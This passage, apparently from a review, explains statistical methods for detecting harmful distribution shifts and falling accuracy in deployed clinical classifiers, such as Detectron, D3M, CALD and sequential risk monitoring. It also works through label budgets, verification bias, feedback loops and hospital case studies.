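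The monitor also averages over the whole period since deployment, so it responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then doubles, the running average after ten more days is only 10.9%. A hospital can restart the monitor at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the second version on artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, including a US health survey. It detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The selector helped even though the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors.

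Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The selector method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. In this setting, its alarms are therefore quite credible, but the lack of an alarm is not good evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

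### Training classifiers to disagree

Disagreement methods look for inputs on which the training data do not determine the right answer. If two classifiers do equally well on familiar images but can give different answers on new ones, the training data offer little support for either answer.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to contradict the deployed one on the monitoring window while remaining accurate on the original training data. For an input $x$ that the deployed classifier assigns to class $f(x)$, the disagreement loss with $N$ classes is

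$$\tilde{\ell}(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log \hat{y}_c$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the new classifier's probability for class $c$. The loss falls as the new classifier moves probability to the other classes. With two classes, this is the same as training on the opposite label.

The full objective adds the ordinary loss on the training data to the disagreement loss, which gives each image in a window of $m$ images a weight of $1/(m+1)$. With 20 images, the disagreements have a total weight of 20/21, slightly less than the weight of one training image. The new classifier should therefore not give up a correct answer on the training data to disagree on the window.

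The test proceeds as follows.

1. Train a classifier to disagree on the window, and stop early if its accuracy on separate normal data falls too far.
2. Remove the images on which it disagrees, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat this up to five times.
3. Calculate the share of the window on which at least one new classifier disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 windows of equal size from unshifted data, and raise an alarm if the real window's share is above the 95th percentile of theirs.

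For example, the new classifiers might disagree on 14 X-rays in a window of 20. If only 5% of normal windows had more than nine disagreements, Detectron would raise an alarm. A second version measures entropy, which is how evenly the classifiers spread their probabilities across the classes, and uses a KS test to compare the window with normal data.

Like the thresholds of the earlier detectors, this calibration doesn't limit how often benign shifts raise alarms, and the main experiments contain no benign shift. A new classifier may be able to disagree with the deployed one on unfamiliar images even when the deployed one is right about all of them. The theorem behind the method shows that extra disagreement implies covariate shift, but it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

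Detectron also needs the original training data and further training for every window. This training takes a lot of compute for a large network, and a hospital that bought its classifier may not have the data.

D3M, the disagreement-based monitor in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids both requirements. The classifier is trained from the start with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different sets of predictions for the same images. D3M compares each set with the classifier's average prediction and records the largest disagreement rate. It does the same on many samples of normal data, and fires when the rate for a new window is unusually high compared with those samples.

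Monitoring then needs only ordinary predictions and some random draws. But a hospital cannot simply add D3M to a finished classifier that lacks the special final layer. The draws also tend to be similar, so the researchers use a *temperature* setting to make them more varied. If the temperature is too high, the monitor may flag every normal window as well as every shift.

The next table compares detection rates, in per cent, for small windows from three datasets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer version of a photograph collection. Camelyon17 contains tissue images used to detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and its shifted images come from a different hospital. The heart disease data are patient records from several countries. The last two columns show results for the two versions of Detectron.

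| Dataset | Inputs in window | KS on softmax outputs | D3M | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7 | 40 | 37 | 35 |
| | 20 | 5 | 45 | 54 | 56 |
| | 50 | 12 | 74 | 83 | 92 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16 | 89 | 97 | 97 |
| | 20 | 38 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| | 50 | 87 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 13 | 38 | 24 | 45 |
| | 20 | 22 | 25 | 57 | 88 |
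| | 50 | 46 | 69 | 82 | 100 |

Disagreement methods clearly needed fewer images than a KS test on softmax outputs. The comparison slightly favours D3M because its stated false alarm level was 10%, compared with 5% for the other methods. D3M's results also varied widely between runs. With 50 heart disease records, its detection rate averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so one training run may produce a much worse monitor than another.

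D3M was also tested on hospital records, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and applied to later half-year periods. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, unlike some of the other detectors. In another test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and older patients were added to the new data. Performance fell, and all the methods detected the change. These tests are more relevant to hospitals than the photograph tests, but they cover only one type of benign shift.

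### Disagreement in models for tables

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, extend the approach to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are models for tabular data. Developers train a PFN on millions of artificial tables. When a user then gives it a labelled table and some new rows, it predicts the missing labels without further training. The researchers used TabPFN and TabICL.

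Their monitor, CALD, starts with a small set of labelled normal rows called the *anchor*. It briefly adjusts the last part of the network to do two things at once: predict the anchor labels correctly, and contradict the network's first predictions on the new batch. The objective is the sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{disagree}}$$

After 50 steps, CALD records the anchor loss and discards the adjustments. If the new rows resemble the anchor, contradicting the predictions on them also damages the predictions on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If they differ, the network can more easily contradict those predictions while still fitting the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. An unusually low anchor loss therefore triggers the alarm. CALD sets the threshold by repeating the procedure on 50 normal batches and taking the 5th percentile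 of their losses.

With 50 calibration batches, the false alarm rate is theoretically at most $0.05 + 1/51$, or about 7%, provided that no shift has occurred and the user has fixed all settings in advance. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, so the bound does not cover those results. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

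The tests of CALD used batches of 128 rows from 14 datasets, seven with benign shifts and seven with harmful ones. Some datasets were ordinary tables, and others contained numerical features that another network had extracted from images or text. With TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the harmful datasets and 71% in the heart disease data. With TabPFN, it flagged only 19% of Camelyon17 batches.

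The next table shows how often CALD correctly stayed silent on each benign dataset.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy, points | Silent with TabPFN | Silent with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 92% | 87% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 0% | 76% |
| Folktables | −3.1 | 98% | 42% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 2% | 0% |
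| CelebA | −4.5 | 27% | 97% |

CALD's most worrying failure for a hospital was on Diabetes Readmission, where it fired on almost every batch even though accuracy rose slightly. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this can happen because accuracy falls only if more data move into the region where the model makes mistakes, while the anchor loss also reacts to changes elsewhere.

Researchers compared CALD with 15 other methods and concluded that it offered the best balance between harmful and benign shifts. Its advantage looks smaller in a simple average over the datasets. GradOrth, one of the methods below, uses a score based on the network's gradients.

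| Method | Silent on benign shifts | Detected harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Highest class probability | 45% | 95% |
| Softmax outputs | 47% | 88% |
| GradOrth | 64% | 76% |
| MMD | 17% | 94% |

CALD with TabICL detected as many harmful shifts as a test on the highest class probability and raised fewer alarms about benign ones. This advantage comes entirely from the Adult Income dataset. Without that dataset, the probability test raised no alarm on 52% of benign batches and CALD on 50%. The comparison is rough because Nguyen and colleagues give separate results by network only for CALD. Still, a hospital should try the simpler probability test before CALD.

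The main theorem shows that the anchor loss falls, on average, when the shift is severe enough. Nguyen and colleagues checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets, and it held on none of them. The mechanism behind the theorem appeared in nine of the ten, which supports the basic idea but does not guarantee detection. Nguyen and colleagues expect that separating harmful from benign shifts better will require an additional signal tied to the region where the model makes mistakes.

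### What the tests counted as harmful

These detection rates depend on how the researchers defined harm. Ginsberg and colleagues used datasets on which accuracy was known to fall, but set no common limit on how large a fall was acceptable. Amoukou and colleagues counted any statistically detectable rise in error, however small, and measured error in two ways. Of their 7,273 artificial shifts, 1,218 were harmful when judged by average error and 2,971 when judged by the share of inputs with high error.

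Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. This limit comes from a statistical bound for 1,280 samples, and it matches the formula

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{1280}} \approx 0.048$$

The same formula gives a limit of 1.5 points with 12,800 samples and 9.7 points with 320. The limit therefore reflects the smallest loss the researchers could reliably measure, and does not show how much loss is safe for patients.

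A stricter tolerance would change the assessment of CALD. If a user could accept a loss of only two points, the shifts in Credit Default, Folktables, Bank Marketing and CelebA would all be harmful. CALD's alarms on Bank Marketing would then be correct, but its failure to raise an alarm on 97% of CelebA batches with TabICL would be a serious error.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the pneumonia classifier used to find 10 of the day's 20 cases and now finds four, with no change in false positives. It makes six more errors on 200 images, so accuracy falls by three points. This shift counts as benign under the 4.8-point limit, even though sensitivity has fallen from 50% to 20%.

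A hospital can instead test a method against its own tolerance for error, using past data that now have labels. It should run the method on each past window in chronological order and compare each estimate with the true sensitivity or accuracy. If the hospital requires 85% accuracy and past estimates were sometimes four points too high, an estimate below 89% is a reason to obtain labels early. The past data should include changes of scanner, season and patient mix, because results from stable months don't show how well the method works when conditions change.

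## Checking performance with a limited number of labels

A hospital that doubts its classifier can ask experts to label some recent images instead of waiting three weeks for the final diagnoses. Labels for a random sample of these images give direct evidence about accuracy, without the assumptions that label-free estimators need. A larger sample lets the hospital detect a smaller loss of accuracy.

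### How many labels a test needs

Let $p_0$ be the classifier's normal accuracy and $p_1$ the lower accuracy that the hospital wants to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number of random labels is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power. Distinguishing 85% accuracy from 90% takes about 250 labels. The hospital would conclude that accuracy had fallen if the classifier classified about 217 or fewer of the 250 cases correctly.

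The same formula works for sensitivity, but only images that show pneumonia count toward the sample size. Telling a sensitivity of 85% from one of 90% takes about 250 pneumonia cases. At a prevalence of 10%, experts have to label about 2,500 randomly sampled images to find that many.

| Fall from 90% to | Random labels needed for accuracy | Random labels needed for sensitivity | Days to collect the images for sensitivity |
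|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 14,700 | 74 |
| 85% | 250 | 2,500 | 13 |
| 80% | 70 | 700 | 4 |

The number of labels needed also depends on the metric's starting value. The classifier in the X-ray example finds 50% of pneumonias, and a share near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 90%. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 620 pneumonia cases, or 6,200 images. A fall to 20% would show up in about 18 cases, which would take less than a day's images to collect.

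The formula assumes the normal accuracy is known exactly. If the hospital has only estimated it from a reference sample the same size as the new one, each sample needs about 540 labels to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

A significant result shows only that accuracy is below 90%, not that it is below 85%. Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test for whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, which suits a regulatory requirement. With a minimum of 85%, this test needs about 340 labels if true accuracy is 80%, but thousands if it is 84%.

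### Testing as the labels arrive

These numbers apply to one test at a planned sample size. As with shift detectors, repeating the test after every batch of labels adds false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) found that dividing the permitted error among the repeated tests prevents these extra false alarms but makes the tests much less powerful.

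Their alternative tracks a model's *risk*, its average loss. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the risk is the error rate.

1. Label a reference sample and calculate an upper confidence bound $U_S$ on the normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable increase in that rate.
3. After each new label or batch $t$, calculate a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the error rate since monitoring began.
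4. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U_S + \varepsilon$.

The lower bound has to be valid at all times, which means that the probability of it *ever* exceeding the true error rate is at most a chosen $\delta_T$. If the upper bound is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$, then

$$P(\text{ever a false alarm}) \le \delta_S + \delta_T$$

A false alarm here includes any alarm about a benign shift, meaning a real change that leaves the error rate within the tolerance. This makes the guarantee much stronger than one from a detector that compares only inputs. The guarantee also holds if the distribution keeps drifting while the monitor runs, as long as the observations are independent.

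This approach requires a large number of labels. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 reference labels gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate. With a normal error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, a similar margin would put the alarm threshold at 17.5%. If the true error rate has risen to 20%, the lower bound must be within 2.5 points of it to trigger the alarm. Even an ordinary 95% bound, calculated once, would need about 700 labels to get that close, and a bound that is valid at all times needs more.

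Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits with three kinds of distortion and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused an alarm. This distortion arguably looked the mildest, so checking changed images by eye can be a poor substitute for labels. In another test, they added three strengths of fog to colour photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

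Like the selector method of Amoukou and colleagues, this monitor averages over the whole period since it started, so it responds slowly to late changes. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least $1/\delta$ steps before a false alarm, where $\delta$ is the limit on each test's false alarm probability. With daily steps, a hospital that wants this average to be at least a year needs a limit of about 0.3%, which delays real alarms.

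### Combining a few labels with many predictions

The hospital has far more images than labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the unlabelled images as well. A second model predicts their labels, and a small set of true labels corrects for the second model's mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

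$$\hat{R} = \tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\hat{R}_{\text{labelled}} - \tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where $\hat{R}$ on the right uses true labels and $\tilde{R}$ uses the second model's predictions.

For example, suppose the second model disagrees with the pneumonia classifier on 12% of 2,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 labelled X-rays, the two models disagree on 11%, but the classifier is wrong on 15%. The disagreement rate is 4 percentage points lower than the error rate on the labelled X-rays, so the hospital adds 4 points to the 12% and estimates an error rate of 16%.

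If the labelled images are a random sample of the same stream, the estimate is correct on average even when the second model is bad, though it is noisier. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both $\tilde{R}$ terms by a weight $\eta$, which they set from past data. If the second model is uninformative, the weight goes to zero and the estimate uses only the true labels.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the true errors and those the second model predicts. In the favourable case, where we use the best weight and have a practically unlimited supply of unlabelled images, this method multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the variance about as much as doubling the number of labels would, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only about as much as adding 10% more labels.

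The corrected estimate for a single batch can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This wider range loosens the confidence bound, which can reduce the gain in detection speed. Zhang and colleagues show that the drop in variance must outweigh this effect for their monitor to be faster than one using labels alone.

They compared the two monitors in experiments with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In the first, they gradually added noise to small photographs, and a larger network predicted the missing labels. The error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the label-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When the deployed network predicted the missing labels instead, the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790.

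In the other main experiment, the researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions, some of them medical. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the new monitor and step 530 with labels alone. The quality of the second model mattered. The alarm came at step 528 with the weakest one and a fixed weight, which was almost no gain over labels alone. Using the strongest one and an adaptive weight moved the alarm to step 450, about a third less delay after step 280 than with labels alone.

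For the X-ray hospital, saving 40 steps would mean saving 640 images, or about three days. That helps if experts label images on the day they arrive, but matters little if labels take three weeks. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that wanted to limit that chance to 5% would have to wait longer for every alarm from either monitor.

### Labelling the least familiar images first

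When a shift detector fires, the hospital can also choose which images to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with those that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data. If the deployed model does badly on them, the shift may be harmful. This check led them to call the tilted sixes harmless. They report that it approximated accuracy on the new data well with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images.

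Labeling 0.1% to 1% of 10,000 images gives only 10 to 100 labels. Even with 100 randomly chosen images, an accuracy estimate of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, so a sample this small can reveal only large losses in accuracy.

Choosing unfamiliar images finds a problem sooner when the new images cause the errors. In the earlier example, portable images make up 30% of the X-rays, and the classifier is right on 70% of them and 91% of the rest. If the hospital labels 50 random images, it should find seven or eight errors, compared with five under normal conditions. A test at the 5% level has less than a 25% chance of detecting this increase. If the 50 least familiar images are all portable, the hospital should find 15 errors, and the same test has about a 96% chance of detecting the problem.

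But the result is the same when portable images make up only 10% of the total. There would be 140 of them in a week, enough to fill the sample, and the classifier would again be right on about 70% of the labelled images. Its overall accuracy would be 89%, well within a tolerance of 5 points. Targeted labelling has found a real weakness in both cases, but the hospital can't tell from it how much the weakness lowers overall accuracy. It also doesn't show that the classifier has become worse on portable images, since it may always have been right on 70% of them.

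To estimate overall accuracy, the hospital has to give every image some chance of selection and correct for unequal chances. If image $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of selection from $N$ images, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. No correction is possible when experts label only the 50 least familiar images, because all the others had a probability of zero.

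A simple solution is to label 50 random portable images and 50 random images from the rest. If the classifier gets 15 and 5 of them wrong, the raw error rate is 20%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives

$$0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 16\%$$

The standard error of this estimate is about 3.5 points, only slightly below the 3.7 points for 100 labels chosen purely at random. But the hospital can now estimate the classifier's performance on portable images from 50 examples instead of about 30.

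Dolin and colleagues also consider choosing images by the classifier's uncertainty. This method needs the same correction, and it is likely to miss errors that the classifier makes with confidence.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

So far, the labels have been correct and available for every image the hospital selects. Hospital records rarely work like this.

If the final diagnosis takes three weeks, a monitor that relies on it can only measure how accurate the classifier was three weeks ago. A hospital could test the classifier on each day's images as soon as some of the diagnoses are in, but easy cases may be diagnosed first, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Waiting until nearly all of a day's diagnoses have arrived avoids this problem but delays any alarm.

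The other way to save time is to use a surrogate label, an earlier or cheaper measure that usually agrees with the true outcome. Dolin and colleagues give the examples of billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission. They warn that such labels may be noisy and that their quality may decline over time.

Even a small share of wrong labels has a noticeable effect. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors, a classifier with an accuracy of 90% appears to have one of

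$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 86\%$$

A hospital that established the 90% with careful diagnoses and then switched to quick labels would see a four-point drop with no change in the classifier. If it uses quick labels for both periods, a true fall from 90% to 85% looks like a fall from 86% to 81.5%, and detecting it takes about 400 labels instead of 250.

When experts make labeling mistakes that are independent of the classifier's errors, a good classifier looks less accurate than it is. Experts who see the classifier's answer before labeling an image may repeat its errors, which makes it look more accurate than it is. They should therefore label monitoring samples without seeing the classifier's output.

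Missing labels can distort the results far more. Patients who test positive often get further tests that settle the diagnosis, while those who test negative may go home without them. The resulting distortion is called *verification bias*. On a normal day, the pneumonia classifier marks 20 images, 10 of them correctly, and misses 10 cases of pneumonia among the 180 images it clears. Suppose doctors determine the true diagnosis for all 20 marked patients but for only 18 of the cleared ones, chosen at random, and find one case of pneumonia among those 18.

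| | Confirmed patients only | Corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias the classifier found | 10 | 10 |
| Pneumonias it missed | 1 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 90% |

Each confirmed patient in the cleared group represents ten patients in that group, so multiplying the group's counts by ten corrects both figures. This works only because the doctors randomly chose which cleared patients to test. If they had tested the 18 who looked most ill, multiplying by ten would exaggerate the number of missed cases. The corrected figures are also very uncertain when they depend on a single patient, so the hospital would need to combine data from many days.

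### When clinicians act on the prediction

A prediction can also change the outcome itself, a problem known as *performativity*. This mainly affects models that predict future events. Treatment prompted by a prediction may well prevent the predicted death or readmission, but it does not change whether yesterday's X-ray showed pneumonia.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians see the predicted risk and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. The paper focuses on positive predictive value, the share of high-risk predictions that come true, and negative predictive value, the share of low-risk predictions that come true. If clinicians mostly treat patients with high predicted risk, the observed positive predictive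 value is too low and the observed negative predictive value is too high.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital without a follow-up appointment. Clinicians schedule appointments for 80 of the 100, chosen at random, and this halves those patients' risk of returning. Then 16 of the treated patients and 8 of the 20 untreated patients return, 24 in total. The positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 40% to 24%, although the model is as good as before. A monitor that ignored the treatment might raise an alarm because the model was helping patients.

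One response is to monitor only the untreated patients, since treatment hasn't changed their outcomes. In the example, 8 of 20 return, which gives the correct 40%. But most untreated patients have low predicted risk, so overall measures such as accuracy or AUC are still misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that this can be valid under either of two conditions.

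The first condition is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The monitor may also account for other recorded factors that influence the decision. This condition fails if clinicians notice something the records lack, such as how ill a patient looks.

The second condition allows for such hidden information but requires its effect to stay constant. If clinicians treat the sickest of the flagged patients, perhaps only 30% of the untreated ones return instead of 40%. The monitor can still detect a change in the model's performance as long as this 10-point gap stays the same. If clinicians come to trust the model more, the gap could easily change, because they would begin to treat patients they previously sent home.

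Clinicians' trust in the model also reduces the evidence available for checking it. If they schedule follow-up for 95 of the 100 flagged patients instead of 80, the number of untreated outcomes falls from 20 to five, and the monitor takes four times as long to collect the same number. If they treat every flagged patient, there is no direct evidence about whether high-risk predictions are right.

Feng and colleagues applied their monitor to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from several hospitals. The monitor raised an alarm about a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a continually retrained version remained well calibrated. They warn that retraining and monitoring must use separate data, because otherwise past outcomes influence both.

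Choosing treatment at random would remove the link between prediction and treatment. The 2023 paper considers this for follow-up appointments, where it may be acceptable if the benefit is uncertain. It would be very hard to justify for sepsis, where withholding antibiotics can kill. A hospital that can't randomise has to rely on assumptions about how clinicians decide, and should at least record which patients they treated and whether they had seen the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this problem, lists CB-PDD, a method that tries to determine whether a model caused a change in its own data.

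Other distortions can occur alongside this one. The 2023 paper notes that clinicians may consult the model only for difficult patients, or too early in a hospital stay. Doctors may also be more willing to readmit a patient previously flagged as high-risk, which makes the model's prediction come true.

### Should this kind of monitoring be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard, at least for models that diagnose disease or predict clinical risk. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and want hospitals to use reproducible tests with stated error rates and assumptions. They point out that US regulators already call for statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. Under their proposal, a hospital first tests for a shift. If it finds one, it tests whether performance has fallen, then looks for the patients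 most affected and collects more labels for them.

There is a strong argument for explicit error rates, because the hospital cannot work out how often a rule such as "investigate when accuracy looks low" will miss a dangerous decline. With a formal test, it can calculate this in advance and may find that its planned sample of 50 labels is far too small.

However, the proposed sequence relies on a shift test without labels, which misses any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for concept shift, but it needs labels, so a hospital has to label some images even when no detector has fired.

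Dolin and colleagues criticise one rival approach, conformal prediction, because it requires data whose order carries no information, and hospital data are correlated over time and within sites. The same criticism applies to all the tests they recommend, because these assume that the observations within each sample are independent and come from a single distribution, which is an even stronger requirement.

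The most practical objection is that labeling takes too much expert time. If an expert needs five minutes per X-ray, 250 labels take about 21 hours and 2,500 take more than 200. A small hospital with 20 X-rays a day would also need four months to collect 2,500 images. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are scarce and list finding ways to use fewer of them as an open problem.

The X-ray hospital could still manage a basic version by labelling 12 random images a day, which would take an hour. That would yield about 250 labels every three weeks, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% most of the time. Detecting an equal fall in sensitivity would take about seven months, so the hospital should reserve extra expert time for when a detector fires.

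## How detectors have performed on hospital records

A hospital considering a detector would want to know how often such tools have caught a real decline in a model's performance, how early they caught it, and how many of their alarms were false. Most studies on hospital data replay old records as if they were arriving live. Because the outcomes are already known, researchers can check how the model performed around the time of each alarm.

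### X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The images date from 2016 to 2020 and include a large natural shift. From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs became common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

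The monitored classifier predicted 14 findings. The researchers ran MMD on 512 image features from an autoencoder, on the classifier's outputs, and on both together. For the COVID-19 test, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier 30-day period, leaving a 30-day gap between the two. They repeated the comparison as they moved both periods forward in time.

The combined detector picked up the start of the first wave and its end, when the moving reference contained pandemic images. Both alarms came late, partly because a 30-day sample holds few COVID-19 images when a wave has just begun. Meanwhile, the classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same.

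By that measure, the detector raised an alarm without a fall in performance. But a steady average is weak evidence that the shift was harmless. The classifier had no output for COVID-19 itself, and an average over 14 findings can hide a large drop in one of them. If the AUC for one finding fell by 0.14 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. The labels came from a program that reads radiology reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such programs too. When they artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more.

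They conclude that aggregate performance is a poor guide to data drift. This is a good reason to track each finding separately, but it doesn't mean that the detector reliably indicates how well the model performs.

The researchers also simulated changes in the patient mix by replacing some of the new images with images from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector was triggered when 5% were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but the figure was 30% for patients aged 65 and over. Part of this difference arises because older patients already made up 62% of the total, compared with 6% for young patients, so more of the replacements left the mix unchanged. The 5% replacement raised the young patients' share by 4.7 percentage points, while the 30% replacement raised the older patients' share by 11.4 points. The detector still needed a change more than twice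 as large among older patients, and Kore and colleagues see a hint of inequity in such differences.

Detection depended as much on sample size as on the patient group. With 4,000 images, the detector found an increase in male patients once 40% of the sample had been replaced with images of men, which would raise their share from 50% to 70% if half the original patients were men. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. The X-ray hospital would need 20 days to collect 4,000 images, and by then the first labels would be about to arrive.

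Kore and colleagues identify a use for drift alarms even when measured performance is steady. Suppose a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women every month to match its original patient mix. The model is wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the mix reverses to 90% women and the hospital keeps the same sample, the measured error rate stays at 9%, but the true rate rises to about 19%. (Kore and colleagues give 23%, which does not follow from their counts.) With an alarm for changes in patient mix, the hospital would know to change its sample.

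### Fewer blood tests and worse predictions

The best evidence that an alarm can accompany real harm comes from seven hospitals in Toronto. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards there between 2010 and 2020. Each day, a neural network used 91 features, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers chose an MMD test on the network's output probabilities as the detector because it did best on artificial shifts, then applied it to real differences between groups of patients, hospitals and periods.

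The detector found shifts for patients who arrived from nursing homes or other acute hospitals. It also found shifts for age groups under 65, and these were larger for younger patients. It found none between men and women. It found a shift when moving from community to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction.

The changes in laboratory practice are more like those that would affect a deployed model. In 2015, two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, to a more sensitive version, but the detector found no shift. It did find two changes at a third hospital, where doctors began to order fewer BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots. The paper contradicts itself about which of these two changes happened first. Predictions got worse for several groups of patients. AUC fell by 0.12 for those with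 respiratory disease, by 0.26 for those with nervous system disease after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive disease after the D-dimer change.

These are serious losses, and an output detector found the shifts behind them without labels. However, the researchers measured performance in many diagnostic groups, some of them probably small, so a few of the largest drops may be partly due to chance. They report losses for the shifts that the detector identified, but not how many alarms came without a loss, how many losses came without an alarm, or how long before a measurable loss the first alarm would have come.

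Whether performance rose or fell also depended on the measure. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but its AUPRC, which depends more on the share of patients flagged as high-risk who die, fell by 0.26.

To test for drift over time, Subasri and colleagues moved a 14-day window through the old records one day at a time. This was a simulation on past data, although they call it prospective. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The longer comparison probably diluted a short, sharp change.

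### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues then tried two kinds of remedy. The first was transfer learning, which takes a model trained on other hospitals' data and adapts it to the hospital that will use it. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the 0.01 difference is well within the variation between results.

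As the researchers adapted a model to more data from community hospitals, it performed steadily worse at academic hospitals. Adapting only the network's final layer to hospitals of the same type improved results at every site except one. The model performed best there when the researchers left one other hospital out of the training data. The two hospitals differed most in the proportion of their patients in a diagnostic category that consisted mainly of palliative patients, for whom the model performed worst.

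The second remedy was to retrain the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model alone. It worked best with the previous 60 days of data (which allowed for late labels), tests on 1,000 hospital stays, a p-value threshold of 0.01, and 120 days between updates. Training for longer made the model overfit the recent data and forget what it had learned before. Using all recent patients worked better than using only those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly.

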